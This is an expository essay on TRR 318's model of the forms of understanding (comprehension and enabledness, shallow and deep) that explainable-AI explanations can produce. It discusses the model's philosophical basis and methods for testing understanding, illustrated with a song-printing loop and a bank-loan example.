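# Katharina Rohlfing and TRR 318 on the forms of understanding an AI explanation can produce

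## The research centre, the question and the 2023 paper

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Interest in it grew because machine-learned models had become opaque even to experts, and because European data protection law increased the pressure for transparency in automated decisions. Researchers broadly agree that an explanation should leave its recipient with a better understanding than before, but they seldom say what understanding is. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) write that little is known about how to conceive of understanding, what forms it can take and how to measure it. They propose that an explanation can produce two kinds of understanding, comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how" to do or decide something), and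 that either kind can be shallow or deep.

*Understanding as a goal*, a Paderborn University press release about this work, gives the example of a guest asking a host about an unfamiliar light switch. The host is the explainer, the guest is the explainee, and the switch with its effect is the explanandum, the thing to explain. The host can say that pressing the switch turns on the light, which will satisfy most guests, or that pressing it closes a circuit, which a guest who wants to repair the lamp may need to know. The host can tell which answer fits from the guest's nod, puzzled look or follow-up question, so the guest helps to shape the explanation. Co-construction is the term for this joint work, in which explainer and explainee build the explanation together, each monitoring the other and adjusting.

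In XAI the explainer can be a machine, which then has the same problem as the host. Heike Buhl, a professor of educational and developmental psychology at Paderborn and the paper's second author, says in the press release that most users need only a superficial understanding when they encounter AI in everyday situations that aren't particularly important. To recognise when users need more than that, a system would ideally interpret what they say and how they behave.

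### TRR 318 and Rohlfing's role

All twenty authors belong to TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre run jointly by Paderborn University and Bielefeld University. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, has financed it since 2021. According to the DFG's *TRR 318* entry, Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn is the centre's spokesperson, which means she heads it and represents it to the funder. She also leads its central administrative project and co-leads two research projects, one on generating explanations that adapt to the person receiving them and one on attention in explanatory dialogues between people and robots.

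TRR 318 draws its members from computer science, linguistics, media studies, philosophy, psychology, sociology and economics. Around 60 scientists worked in its first funding phase, from 2021 to 2025. They studied how people explain things to one another and to machines, and built initial systems that adjust an explanation step by step as the user responds. The centre reports from those years that people's needs for explanation differ widely and can change within a single interaction. This result bears directly on the paper because, if this is right, no single form of understanding can be the goal of every explanation.

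The second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029. The plan in Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* starts from the criticism that developers' requirements, rather than users', have driven XAI. The researchers want systems that work out together with the user which circumstances matter to an explanation, such as the user's task, professional role and earlier interactions. They tie this to the European Union's right to explanation, because a person who wants to contest an AI output needs an explanation relevant to that purpose. In *Developing explanations together* (2025), a Bielefeld University interview with the centre's two spokespersons, Rohlfing put the aim more generally, saying that an understandable output is not enough and that users must be able to shape the interaction and engage actively with the information.

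### Explanation as a social practice

The model is based on a view of explaining that is older than the centre. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) set out this view in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, which appeared online in December 2020 and in the September 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, so later work cites it under 2021. It too has twenty authors, eight of whom also co-wrote the paper on forms of understanding.

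They find three limitations in XAI research. The first is the assumption that an explanation is complete once it accurately describes a system's inner workings. On that assumption, what is to be explained exists independently of the conversation, making information available is enough for understanding, and understanding enables the person to act. It would then not matter who receives the explanation. The authors reject this reasoning because people differ in what they can do with the same information, and most people have no clear picture of how systems process their data or for what purposes.

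Their second criticism concerns personalisation. Some XAI researchers already fit explanations to a user's expertise, role or personality, but they settle these traits before the conversation starts. Rohlfing and colleagues want the explainer to track the explainee's progress during the conversation. The third criticism is that researchers usually treat the gap in the explainee's knowledge as fixed and identifiable in advance. In the paper's example, an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further qualifications to a job seeker. She may want to know the reasons for the recommendation, or whether to accept it. The explanandum becomes clear only as she and the explainer talk.

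Two mechanisms carry the process. Monitoring means watching the partner for evidence of understanding, partial understanding or misunderstanding. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks, means giving temporary support just above what the learner can manage alone. The authors combine the two in a small formal scheme. The explainee has a conception of the explanandum at time $t$, written $C_{EE}[t]$, which changes as the talk goes on. The explainer cannot see it and has to infer a model of it from the explainee's signals, $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$. The explainer also has a goal, $G_{ER}[t]$, which stands for what the explainee should come to understand, and this goal can change too. At each point the explainer estimates the difference

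$$\Delta\big(G_{ER}[t],\; M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])\big)$$

and chooses the next step of the explanation accordingly.

Rohlfing and colleagues follow the scheme with a list of open research questions, including which signals show that someone has understood, how an explainer computes the difference, and how the goal shifts in response. They also do not specify what $G$ may contain. The later model of comprehension and enabledness can be read as an answer to this, since it describes the kinds of understanding an explainer might aim for.

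Rohlfing and colleagues call the social context around the conversation the macrolevel. At this level, explaining is a social practice, a routine with recognised roles that exists before any two people take it up. Following the linguist Miriam Morek, they divide it into five jobs: establishing that the topic is relevant, settling on an explanandum, setting out the procedural, conceptual or causal relations, closing, and moving on to other talk. Knowledge passes mainly in the third job. They therefore disagree with the computer scientist Tim Miller, whose 2019 survey brought findings from the social sciences into XAI and who described explaining as knowledge transfer. They accept that transfer happens but see it as one part of a longer sequence, and they hold that the social setting (who has authority, how much time there is, what each party may ask) affects how people interpret it.

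The evidence for monitoring is stronger than the evidence for its role in AI explanations. In the most striking experiment cited in the 2020 article, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs made eight times as many errors when monitoring the partner was impossible. Like most of the other findings cited, this one comes from a task other than explaining. The article acknowledges that what holds for interaction in general still needs checking for explanatory dialogue, and that findings on scaffolding in such dialogue are lacking. Its formal scheme also leaves out the macrolevel. The article is therefore best read as a well-motivated research programme, and much of the centre's later work is an attempt to fill it in.

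### From "enabling" to "enabledness"

Near the end of that article, the authors remark that understanding in everyday explanations ranges from deep to partial, and from enabling a further action to comprehending relationships and procedures. This single sentence already contains both contrasts in the later model, but does not define them. An earlier passage on technical artefacts makes the idea somewhat more concrete. Someone who wants to know how a car works needs an account of its mechanism, while someone who wants to drive needs to know only the car's purpose and the parts of the mechanism that bear on using it.

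The distinction is explicit in the centre's funding proposal. The *Understanding* page of INF Wiki, hosted at Bielefeld University, reproduces the passage. The applicants object that the current debate on explainable systems treats understanding as a matter of receiving "enough information", a phrase they take from Miller. They tie understanding instead to what is relevant for the explainee, and they separate two practices. "Enabling" covers explanations given in the context of choosing or performing an action. "Comprehension" refers to a reflexive awareness that may lead to a conceptual framework reaching beyond what a person can immediately perceive. The applicants expect the individual projects to produce further distinctions.

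Buschmeier and colleagues kept much of this. They describe comprehension as, at best, a conceptual framework that goes beyond the immediately perceivable, which is nearly the proposal's own description. But they changed the proposal's other term from enabling, a kind of explanation that an explainer gives, to enabledness, a condition the explainee ends up in. The change matters for evaluation because an explanation meant to enable someone may fail to do so, or may leave the person with some comprehension that nobody planned. Once the terms describe outcomes, a researcher can compare what the explainer intended with what the explainee can afterwards say and do.

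The objection to "enough information" also explains why the distinction seemed necessary. If understanding depended only on the amount of information, a failed explanation could be fixed by adding more. Rohlfing and colleagues had already argued that more information is not always better than less, and that partial knowledge may let a person act quickly and accurately enough. The job seeker who has to accept or reject a recommendation by tomorrow might be helped more by two sentences about where the proposed training would lead than by a full account of the algorithm.

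### Versions and authorship

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) posted *Forms of Understanding of XAI-Explanations* as a preprint in November 2023 and revised it in May and October 2025. They published the journal version, *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, in *Cognitive Systems Research*, volume 94 (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). "For" suits the argument better than "of", since the explainee is supposed to understand the explanandum by means of the explanation.

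The core of the model did not change between 2023 and 2025. Both abstracts define comprehension and enabledness in the same words, place both on the same range from shallow to deep, and describe deep understanding of both kinds as a prerequisite for agency, roughly a person's capacity to control and adapt their environment. The visible difference is that the 2025 abstract adds philosophy to the contributing disciplines listed in 2023, which were computer science, linguistics, sociology and psychology. The October 2025 version also contains a section on a bank loan.

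Under its present title, the paper discusses two philosophical disputes and sets both aside. The first is whether understanding comes before explanation or consists in knowing a good explanation. The second is whether understanding differs from knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person can acquire pieces of knowledge one at a time and rather easily, whereas understanding requires connecting them into a structured whole. The paper treats the difference as marginal for its purposes and equates understanding something through an explanation with knowing something. It also adopts the assumption, "for theoretical convenience", that explanations can transfer knowledge and so lead to understanding.

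These simplifications are reasonable in a paper that aims for a usable classification, but they have drawbacks. The paper places the idea that understanding consists in the connections between facts under "deep" comprehension, as a matter of degree, while the philosophers in question regard it as a difference in kind. The talk of knowledge transfer also fits a little awkwardly with the 2020 article, which objected to describing explanation in those terms alone. Buschmeier and colleagues do retain the interactive view, and they stress that knowledge has subjective components, so two people who read the same book will not know the same things afterwards.

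According to the paper's author contribution statement, Buhl, Hendrik Buschmeier and Friederike Kern supervised it, and Rohlfing was among those who wrote the original draft. Its claims belong to all the authors jointly. The university's record of the journal version links it to eight of the centre's subprojects. Five come from the area that studies the process of explaining, and none from the area devoted to representing and computing explanations. That fits the paper's content, because the model classifies what happens in people, and the authors leave it to others, or to later work, to build a system that can detect it.

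### Everyday explanations

Buschmeier and colleagues limit themselves to everyday explanations, using "everyday" in a technical sense. A scientific explanation, as they use the term, typically answers a why-question, conveys causal knowledge, follows rules of logic and may aim at a general law. One can judge it as a finished product. An everyday explanation may answer a what, where or how question. It takes place between particular partners in a particular situation, and it can be crude, incomplete or even inaccurate and still meet the explainee's needs. It can also be quite sophisticated, because the two kinds differ more in purpose and form than in difficulty.

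Rohlfing and colleagues had used the same contrast to criticise XAI, which they thought had concentrated on the scientific type of explanation, an accurate and complete account of a model. They pointed out that in ordinary talk, knowledge gaps often emerge during the conversation, as when clearing up one point makes someone notice another. The explanandum becomes a "moving target", so an explanation prepared in advance may be accurate but answer a question that the explainee no longer has.

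This choice gives the paper an unusually wide scope. It covers a system that explains its output to a user, but also a person who teaches someone a board game, a tutor who introduces a programming concept to a novice, and a teacher who explains a grammar rule to a language learner. This breadth is useful because researchers can study human explainers, who are good at adapting, and look for what a machine would have to imitate. It also means that little in the model is specific to AI. The authors use two examples to define their terms, a loop in a short computer program and the English present progressive tense.

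## Comprehension and enabledness, shallow and deep

In Buschmeier and colleagues' model, comprehension is conceptual knowledge. A person who comprehends something remembers facts about it and experiences with it. Enabledness is the ability to carry out mental or physical actions competently and flexibly. They hold that comprehension is always explicit, so books and spoken instruction can convey it, but that enabledness is at least partly tacit and therefore hard to share in words. They concentrate on mental skills such as written division and programming, because cycling or knitting may require more demonstration than explanation.

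Both definitions come from research on learning. In 1996 the educational researchers Ton de Jong and Monica Ferguson-Hessler distinguished four types of knowledge that people use to solve problems, and Buschmeier and colleagues build on two of them. Comprehension corresponds to conceptual knowledge, which is knowledge of facts, concepts and principles, and enabledness corresponds to procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of actions that turn one state into another. De Jong and Ferguson-Hessler also described knowledge as more or less deep. Shallow conceptual knowledge consists of symbols or formulas, and shallow procedural knowledge consists of rules or recipes. A person with deep knowledge knows how concepts relate and sees the point of each action.

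The other source is Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of what students should learn, which a group of American examiners published in 1956 and a later group revised in 2001. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, presents the revision as a table. Its rows are four kinds of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about thinking). Its columns are six processes a student can carry out with that knowledge: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Buschmeier and colleagues assign factual and conceptual knowledge to comprehension and procedural knowledge to enabledness, leave out metacognitive knowledge, and treat the six processes as running from shallow to deep.

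The levels of Bloom's revised taxonomy are rather loose. Krathwohl reports that the revisers relaxed the strict order because explaining something (part of "understand") can be harder than executing a procedure (part of "apply"). Buschmeier and colleagues add that "creating" can mean producing a new sentence or a new scientific article, which differ greatly in difficulty. The taxonomy also complicates the distinction between comprehension and enabledness. Krathwohl defines applying as using a procedure in a given situation, so someone who moves up the levels to comprehend more also acquires abilities.

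Depth is a matter of degree in the model, and what counts as deep depends on the domain, the explanation and the goal. A web developer's knowledge of loops may be deep enough for repairing a shop's website but shallow in a course on the theory of computation. In general, comprehension deepens as a person acquires more concepts, connects them more closely and becomes better able to reason about things that are not in front of them. Enabledness deepens as a person becomes better able to act in changed circumstances and to choose well among outside resources, such as a colleague, a web search or a chatbot.

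According to the paper, an explanation can produce a false structure at a very deep level. A user could therefore come away with a detailed, well-connected but wrong picture of how an AI system reaches its decisions.

### The four fields in a short program

Crossing the two kinds of understanding with the two ends of the scale gives four fields. The authors illustrate them with a program that prints the counting song "99 Bottles". Shortened, it looks like this:

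```
counter ← 99
while counter > 0:
    print the opening lines, using counter
    counter ← counter − 1
    print the last line, using counter
```

The second line contains the stopping criterion. The computer tests it before each verse and repeats the indented lines as long as the counter is above zero. The program has a small fault in that it prints "1 bottles" when the counter reaches one. The following account combines the paper's descriptions of the program and of typical learners.

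| Field | What the person can state | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension, shallow enabledness (a beginner) | The program prints the song, and the indented lines repeat while the counter is above zero. | Start the song at 77 bottles or make it stop early. |
| Shallow comprehension, deep enabledness (an experienced, self-taught programmer) | Little more than the beginner, apart from an informal reason for choosing a condition. | Get the conditions of new loops right from experience, and repair "1 bottles". |
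| Deep comprehension, shallow enabledness (someone who knows the theory but lacks practice) | The loop ends because its own instructions change the value that the condition tests. The same construct could repeat an interrupted download until the file is complete. | Make small changes, but not write a different version without errors. |
| Deep comprehension, deep enabledness (an expert) | All of this, with reasons for preferring one condition to another. | Choose and write a condition that suits a new task and programming language, and repair "1 bottles". |

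The authors warn that the diagram is a simplification and that its two axes are not independent. One edit they class as shallow enabledness, making the counter fall by two at each step, shows why. It changes only a single digit, but the counter then goes from 1 to −1 within the final verse, and the song ends with "-1 bottles". Foreseeing this takes comprehension, because the person making the edit must know that the computer does not test the condition again until the verse is over.

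Buschmeier and colleagues have more general reasons for linking comprehension and enabledness. An observer can detect comprehension only through something the person does, even if that is just answering a question. They also cite research on language production that suggests both rest on shared representations in the brain. They conclude that very shallow comprehension does not occur together with very deep enabledness in real life.

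### How people move between the fields

In the model, people move between the fields by bootstrapping, a term from research on how children acquire language. A child's progress with the sounds of a language, for example, supports progress with its grammar. Similarly, people comprehend more when they apply what they know to a new situation, and they can do more when they learn about mechanisms they could not see before. A novice with some background in computing might alter the song program and watch what changes. Another, who knows the syntax but has never programmed, might work out the output on paper. Either activity can improve comprehension, although according to the paper, trying things out without any theory may also leave the novice with a wrong idea of how the loop works.

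The paper sketches three trajectories in which comprehension and enabledness diverge. In one, automation, comprehension may fall as skill rises. Practice merges separate steps into a single routine and turns stated rules into habits, a process the psychologist John Anderson called compilation. The rules then become harder to recall. The paper's example is a fluent bilingual who switches between languages without being aware of any rules for doing so.

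Outside resources can raise enabledness without raising comprehension. Someone who cannot program may run a script by putting ready-made commands in the right place, and may manage it again in a slightly different setting, without learning what the commands mean. The authors think this has limits, because choosing a suitable resource and asking it a precise question takes some conceptual knowledge. Those limits must depend on the resource, since a user needs less knowledge to get a working program from a chatbot that can handle vague requests than from a web search. The example also shows a tension in the authors' account of deep enabledness, which includes both using resources flexibly and being able to do without them. A person may be able to get good programs out of a chatbot but unable to write any alone.

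Comprehension may also lag behind enabledness and catch up in steps. A language learner can complete grammar exercises with the help of a textbook or tutor before the underlying rule makes sense, and a further explanation may then bring a sudden gain. This trajectory is the most encouraging for someone designing explanations, because a user who has only learned to operate a system may still be on the way to comprehending it. All three trajectories are schematic curves based largely on research into automation and second-language learning, and they are not fitted to measurements of people receiving explanations.

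### Inert knowledge and agency

The reverse gap, deep comprehension with shallow enabledness, has a longer history in education. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote about inert ideas in 1929, and psychologists now call knowledge that people have but do not use "inert knowledge". In the paper's example, a person has learned a great deal about hand spinning, including the types of spinning wheel, the properties of fibres, and how twist holds a thread together. They still do not know how fast to draw out the fibre or how to correct a mistake, so they cannot spin usable yarn.

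Buschmeier and colleagues list several explanations for inert knowledge, which a person has but does not apply, and these call for different remedies. The person may see no benefit in applying the knowledge, or may not recognise the occasion for it, like a student who has studied learning strategies but fails to notice that a problem at school is about them. The knowledge may also never have become routine, in which case practice would help more than further explanation. Some theorists do not regard inert knowledge as a defect, because they think all knowledge is bound to the situations in which people acquire it. Buschmeier and colleagues call such cases rare, but also describe them as a persistent problem that often occurs in education. The research they cite on prevalence suggests that such cases are common, which weakens their argument that comprehension and enabledness are tightly linked.

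The authors tie agency, a person's control over their (digital) environment, to having both comprehension and enabledness, because each leaves a gap without the other. Among the other definitions they review is the media scholar Nick Couldry's, which requires action based on reflection, where people can give an account of what they have done, and excludes mere acts such as clicking a button. Someone with only enabledness can act but may be unable to give that account, while someone with only comprehension may have the account but be unable to act on it.

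The paper's bank-loan example applies this to AI. A website automatically rejects a client's loan application and offers counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result. The client's comprehension grows as they ask about income, loan amount and repayment term, and learn that the inputs depend on one another and that small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. Their enabledness grows as they experiment more and become able to predict the decision for new inputs. They can then work out which loans they could get.

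The authors say that this gives the client agency, but it does so only within limits that no explanation can remove. A client who predicts every decision correctly may still be unable to raise their income or contest the bank's rules, so understanding is at most one condition of agency here. The authors are also inconsistent about how much understanding agency requires, asking in one place for a medium to high degree of both comprehension and enabledness and in another for deep understanding of both. Near the end of the paper, they widen the meaning of agency to include healthy distrust of AI and the power to overcome discrimination, neither of which follows from comprehension and enabledness as they define them.

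### Whether deep skill needs comprehension

The paper's second example casts doubt on the claim that nobody reaches the deepest enabledness without comprehension. Native speakers of English form the present progressive correctly and know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read", but many cannot explain their choice. The paper places such speakers in the field of shallow comprehension and deep enabledness, and it is hard to see what a deeper ability to use the tense would be.

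Their wording suggests a reply. They say that few complex actions "following explanations" reach the deepest level while comprehension stays shallow, and they describe native grammar as something people learn implicitly. Nobody explained the progressive to these speakers as small children, so their skill lies outside a model of what explanations produce. This reply is sound, but it makes the claim much narrower. The claim is now that people who acquire a skill through explanation need comprehension along the way, rather than that all deep skill requires it. The automation trajectory suggests that even these people may later lose some of their comprehension and keep the skill.

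The authors could instead raise the standard for the deepest skill. They do something like this for agency, saying that a competent speaker must also be able to reflect on linguistic choices by reference to grammar. But if deep enabledness included giving reasons, the claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how skill develops.

A better solution is to allow that people can have a practical grasp of something they cannot put into words. Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, distinguishes theoretical from practical understanding but argues that they share an underlying nature. He holds that skilled action differs from reflex and mimicry because the agent's grasp of the action guides it. Following the philosopher John Campbell, he contrasts skill with "phrasebook" knowledge, which supplies correct moves only for familiar cases. Skill is systematic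 and general, and it carries over to new situations.

By this standard, the native speaker can do far more than someone with a phrasebook, since she can put a verb she learned this morning into the progressive. Yet she has little comprehension, in the sense of conceptual knowledge she can state. Buschmeier and colleagues tend to treat enabledness without comprehension as either rote performance or dependence on outside help, but neither describes her. Their claim is more plausible for tasks like programming, where people must deal with unfamiliar failures and often must discuss them with others. A study could test the claim for such tasks by teaching people a skill with and without the concepts behind it.

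### Comprehension without words

The description of comprehension as always explicit conflicts with evidence cited later in the paper. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues studied learners who failed to solve certain mathematical problems and could not explain their solutions. Some made gestures as they talked that conveyed information relevant to the right answer and missing from their words. These learners were also more likely than others to benefit from further explanation. In other research cited in the paper, people could judge whether a problem was likely to have a solution even when they could not find one.

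Buschmeier and colleagues interpret the gestures as a sign of initial comprehension and speak of "implicit conceptual knowledge". They add that comprehension becomes explicit as it deepens. This position is more defensible than the original definition, and the model requires it, because under the original definition these learners would have no comprehension and their readiness to learn would be unexplained.

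If, as the correction implies, both comprehension and enabledness can be tacit, the ability to put something into words no longer separates them. Nor is that ability sufficient evidence of depth, since the authors point out that people can learn definitions by rote. The remaining difference is in content, with comprehension concerning how things are and how they relate, and enabledness concerning what to do. A person who can perform a task but not explain it might then have shallow comprehension, comprehension that practice has made tacit, or comprehension that is just forming. An explainer should respond differently to each, so the choice of test is important.

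### Knowledge and understanding

The model treats understanding gained from an explanation as a form of knowledge. Many philosophers would object that understanding has to connect what a person knows, while a piece of knowledge can be isolated. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or what rain is. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, goes further and describes understanding as comprehending structures that do not consist of statements, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character. If she is right, a list of known facts cannot amount to understanding, however long it is.

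*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) describes a situation close to that of someone receiving an explanation from an AI system. The gauges in a driver's car go dead, and a mechanic tells him that a bad ignition switch is the cause. The driver has every reason to believe this, but he does not see how a switch could have that effect. Even if the mechanic told him more, the driver could accept each statement on trust without ever grasping the connection.

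Grimm nevertheless concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Like other knowledge, it requires truth and rules out certain kinds of luck. Someone who finds a warm refrigerator unplugged may feel that they understand what happened, but they do not understand it if a short circuit broke the refrigerator and someone pulled the plug afterwards. For Grimm, understanding differs from other knowledge because it includes grasping, which he explains as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

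This is close to what Buschmeier and colleagues expect at the deeper levels of comprehension. Their example of going beyond the obvious is being able to say what the program would print if someone changed the starting value or the subtraction. Grimm is also sympathetic to the suggestion that the driver with the bad switch differs from the mechanic only in how deeply he understands, which fits the model. The objection is therefore strongest for shallow comprehension. A person who can report that the program prints a song has shallow comprehension according to the model, but on Zagzebski's view has not yet understood the program.

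Grimm's account raises two other problems for the model. He requires understanding to be true, whereas the model allows it to be partly false, as with the deep but false structure mentioned earlier. He also explains grasping as an ability, so a person with deep comprehension already has a kind of know-how, which makes the boundary between the model's two kinds of understanding harder to draw. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The encyclopedia entry cites Kareem Khalifa, who accepts that understanding involves abilities but considers them quite ordinary, and Emily Sullivan, who argues that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability to track the facts.

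Buschmeier and colleagues equate understanding with knowledge, which lets them build on existing classifications of knowledge and learning goals. This is sensible for a model meant to help several disciplines describe the results of explanations. But they do not say where on the scale of depth a person's facts become connected enough to count as more than a list.

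## How to test whether an explanation worked

If explanations can produce different forms of understanding, whether one worked depends on which form the person wanted. An explanation that enables a guest to switch on a lamp succeeds if the guest wanted light, but fails if the guest wanted to repair the lamp. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that people sometimes want only shallow comprehension or enabledness, and that developers of XAI have to allow for this. A shallow result can therefore be a full success, and no single score can rank explanations for all purposes.

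*Towards a Framework for Assessing Explanation Quality*, a project page from the Hannover research centre L3S, describes a TRR 318 project that ran from 2021 to 2025. It defines an explaining process as successful when the explanation produces the intended form of understanding (enabling or comprehension) in the explainee. The researchers wanted to find out which features successful explanations share across settings and which depend on the setting.

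This definition does not specify whose intention counts. Host and guest may want different things, and according to TRR 318's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, the partners in a co-constructed explanation negotiate the form of understanding as they go. The goal may therefore change during the conversation. A researcher could ask both partners what they want before and after the conversation, and judge the result against each answer. Without such a record, almost any explanation could pass as a success, because the researcher could choose the goal to match whatever the explainee learned.

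### Tests for each form

Testing has to begin before the explanation, since people may already know what they can say or do afterwards. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a set of questionnaires from 1986 that combines true-or-false questions about the domain, people's estimates of their own knowledge, and questions about how often they have used the thing being explained. A further questionnaire covers their attitudes to the domain. Buschmeier and colleagues object that asking only about the domain, though simpler, ignores most of what a person brings to an explanation. For example, someone who has never dealt with an automated loan decision may still know how to work out a monthly repayment.

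After the explanation, a researcher can test shallow comprehension by asking the explainee for a summary, which only requires them to work with material still in front of them. The researcher can test deeper comprehension with questions that must be answered in words. The more demanding questions are about something the explainee cannot see, such as what would happen if part of the thing being explained were different.

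To test enabledness, the researcher varies how much the task differs from the explained case. Shallow to intermediate enabledness is tested with tasks that people can do using much the same resources they had during the explanation. To test deep enabledness, the researcher changes the resources or sets a new problem in the same domain. For example, someone who has just learned about the counting-song program might first change its starting number with the code in view, and later write a loop for another purpose.

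What a test measures depends partly on whether people can still see the explanation. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, participants answered comprehension questions after the explanation had disappeared. The paper acknowledges that their scores reflect short-term memory as well as comprehension. Leaving the explanation on the screen avoids this but makes it easier to copy an answer, which is one reason to include a task whose answer is not in the explanation.

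Researchers can also measure automation by the time a person takes, or by the number of errors relative to the whole performance. To detect skill without comprehension, they can set a task and then ask the person how they did it and why it worked. Buschmeier and colleagues take success that the person cannot explain as a likely sign of shallower comprehension, though the person's comprehension may still be forming. A second explanation might help tell these cases apart, since it should be more useful to someone whose comprehension is still forming.

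For both kinds of deep understanding, Rohlfing and her colleagues reject tests that only require people to recall facts. They adopt the education researcher David Perkins's criterion that people understand something when they can "think and act flexibly around what they know". For Perkins, a learner who cannot get beyond rote and routine lacks understanding. His criterion is a good reason to test people with unfamiliar problems, but it is too strict for the model as a whole. Under the model, a person who can summarise an explanation but do nothing more with it has shallow comprehension, which Perkins would not count as understanding.

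### Subjective and objective understanding

All of these tests are meant to measure objective understanding, which is how well a person has actually understood. Subjective understanding is how well they think they have understood. Buschmeier and colleagues expect the two to differ, probably more for comprehension than for enabledness. They do not say why, but feedback is a plausible reason. A novice who edits a program and gets an error message learns at once that the edit was wrong, whereas a mistaken idea of why a loop stops can go unnoticed for a long time.

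That reason applies only when people try things out. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire on how well people feel able to predict a system's behaviour, and used it in an experiment in which 200 people worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable people found the program, but not how often they predicted its output correctly. When the program behaved more randomly, people predicted its output less accurately but did not rate it as less predictable. The ratings did help to predict who would answer correctly. Still, the result suggests that self-reports of enabledness can also be inaccurate, at least when the ability is predicting what a system will do.

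Satisfaction ratings are an even weaker substitute for a test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people decide at what age hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice problems, one group received useful explanations, another received empty explanations that added no new information, and a third received none. All three groups then solved ten more problems without help. The group given useful explanations earned higher accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Its errors were smaller than those of the group given empty explanations, but not significantly smaller than those of the group given none. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, so a researcher who collected only these ratings would have missed the difference.

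The same problem arises during a conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish claims of understanding, such as "I see" or a nod, from demonstrations of it. People can say "I see" out of politeness, or because they wrongly think they have understood. A correct action is better evidence, and so is a follow-up question that makes sense only if the person has understood. If the host says that the switch closes a circuit, and the guest asks whether a broken wire would also keep the light off, the guest has used the explanation. Buschmeier and colleagues also cite research on dental students who claimed to understand a procedure, but whose supervisors could tell that they did not from the way they moved to look into the patient's mouth. The researchers conclude that an XAI system should recognise the different kinds of evidence and weigh them accordingly.

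The way researchers collect self-reports can distort them too. Buschmeier and colleagues warn that an explainer's question may bias the answer, and that more complex and detailed questions are more likely to do so. Shymanski and colleagues describe earlier work by Michael Chromik and others in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. To measure how much an explanation inflates confidence, researchers should therefore ask for the rating before the test, and perhaps again afterwards.

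### The bank-loan case

The counterfactual explanations in the paper's bank-loan example tell a client what change to the application would have led to approval. Let $x$ be a rejected loan application, $f$ the system that decides on it, and $d$ a measure of how far apart two applications are. A common way to find a counterfactual is to look for the closest application that the system would approve:

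$$x' = \underset{z\,:\,f(z)=\text{approve}}{\arg\min}\; d(x, z)$$

The explanation then consists of the differences between $x$ and $x'$, which depend on the choice of $d$. The applicant will hear about the repayment term or the amount, depending on which one $d$ assigns a low value for a small change. The explanation describes one way to get approval and does not reveal the rest of the bank's procedure.

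Buschmeier and colleagues note that filling in the form already gives the client in their example some comprehension, because the decision probably depends on what the bank asks about. To learn more from the counterfactuals, the client has to know how to read one and how to use several systematically, and not everyone will have these skills. In another study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the features of the application. Testers should therefore check whether people can read an explanation before attributing a poor result to its content.

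The four test items below are illustrations, not examples from the paper. They concern an invented bank that approves a loan if the monthly repayment, ignoring interest, is no more than a fifth of the applicant's monthly income. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month asks for €12,000 over 24 months. The bank rejects her because she would have to repay €500 a month and her limit is €400. It explains on its website that it would have approved the loan over 30 months, or with an income of €2,500. She can try other applications on the website before the test.

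| Illustrative item | What it tests | Her response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating: "I understand how the bank decides", from 1 to 7. | Subjective comprehension | 6 |
| Comprehension question: Why can a longer term turn a rejection into an approval? | Objective comprehension | "The bank prefers loans over 30 months." This is wrong, since a longer term helps by lowering the monthly repayment. |
| Near task: With the website open, change your application so that the bank approves it. | Shallow enabledness | She sets the term to 30 months, which is correct. |
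| New task: Without the website, say whether a friend who earns €3,000 a month can borrow €21,600 over 30 months. If not, what term would work? | Deep enabledness | "Yes, because it is 30 months." This is wrong, since the repayment would be €720 and the limit is €600. The friend needs 36 months. |

The explanation worked if the applicant only wanted this loan, but it failed if she also wanted to plan future applications or advise her friend. Her answer to the comprehension question suggests it failed because she mistook one route to approval for a general preference of the bank. An average of the four results would hide this. Another applicant might explain the role of the monthly repayment correctly but get the friend's case wrong, and would probably benefit more from practice than from further explanation.

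According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may guess or may recognise an answer they could not have produced. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) measures prediction accuracy but also includes separate questions about how a model works, since people may predict well from their intuitions about the domain. For example, almost anyone could guess that a higher income helps with a loan, so the new task asks for a specific loan term. The applicant could have repeated 30 months from the website, so the correct answer is deliberately different.

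### Whether comprehension and enabledness need separate scores

Observers can detect comprehension only through what people do, and Buschmeier and colleagues concede that the abilities that reveal it are also signs of enabledness, which makes the two harder to measure separately.

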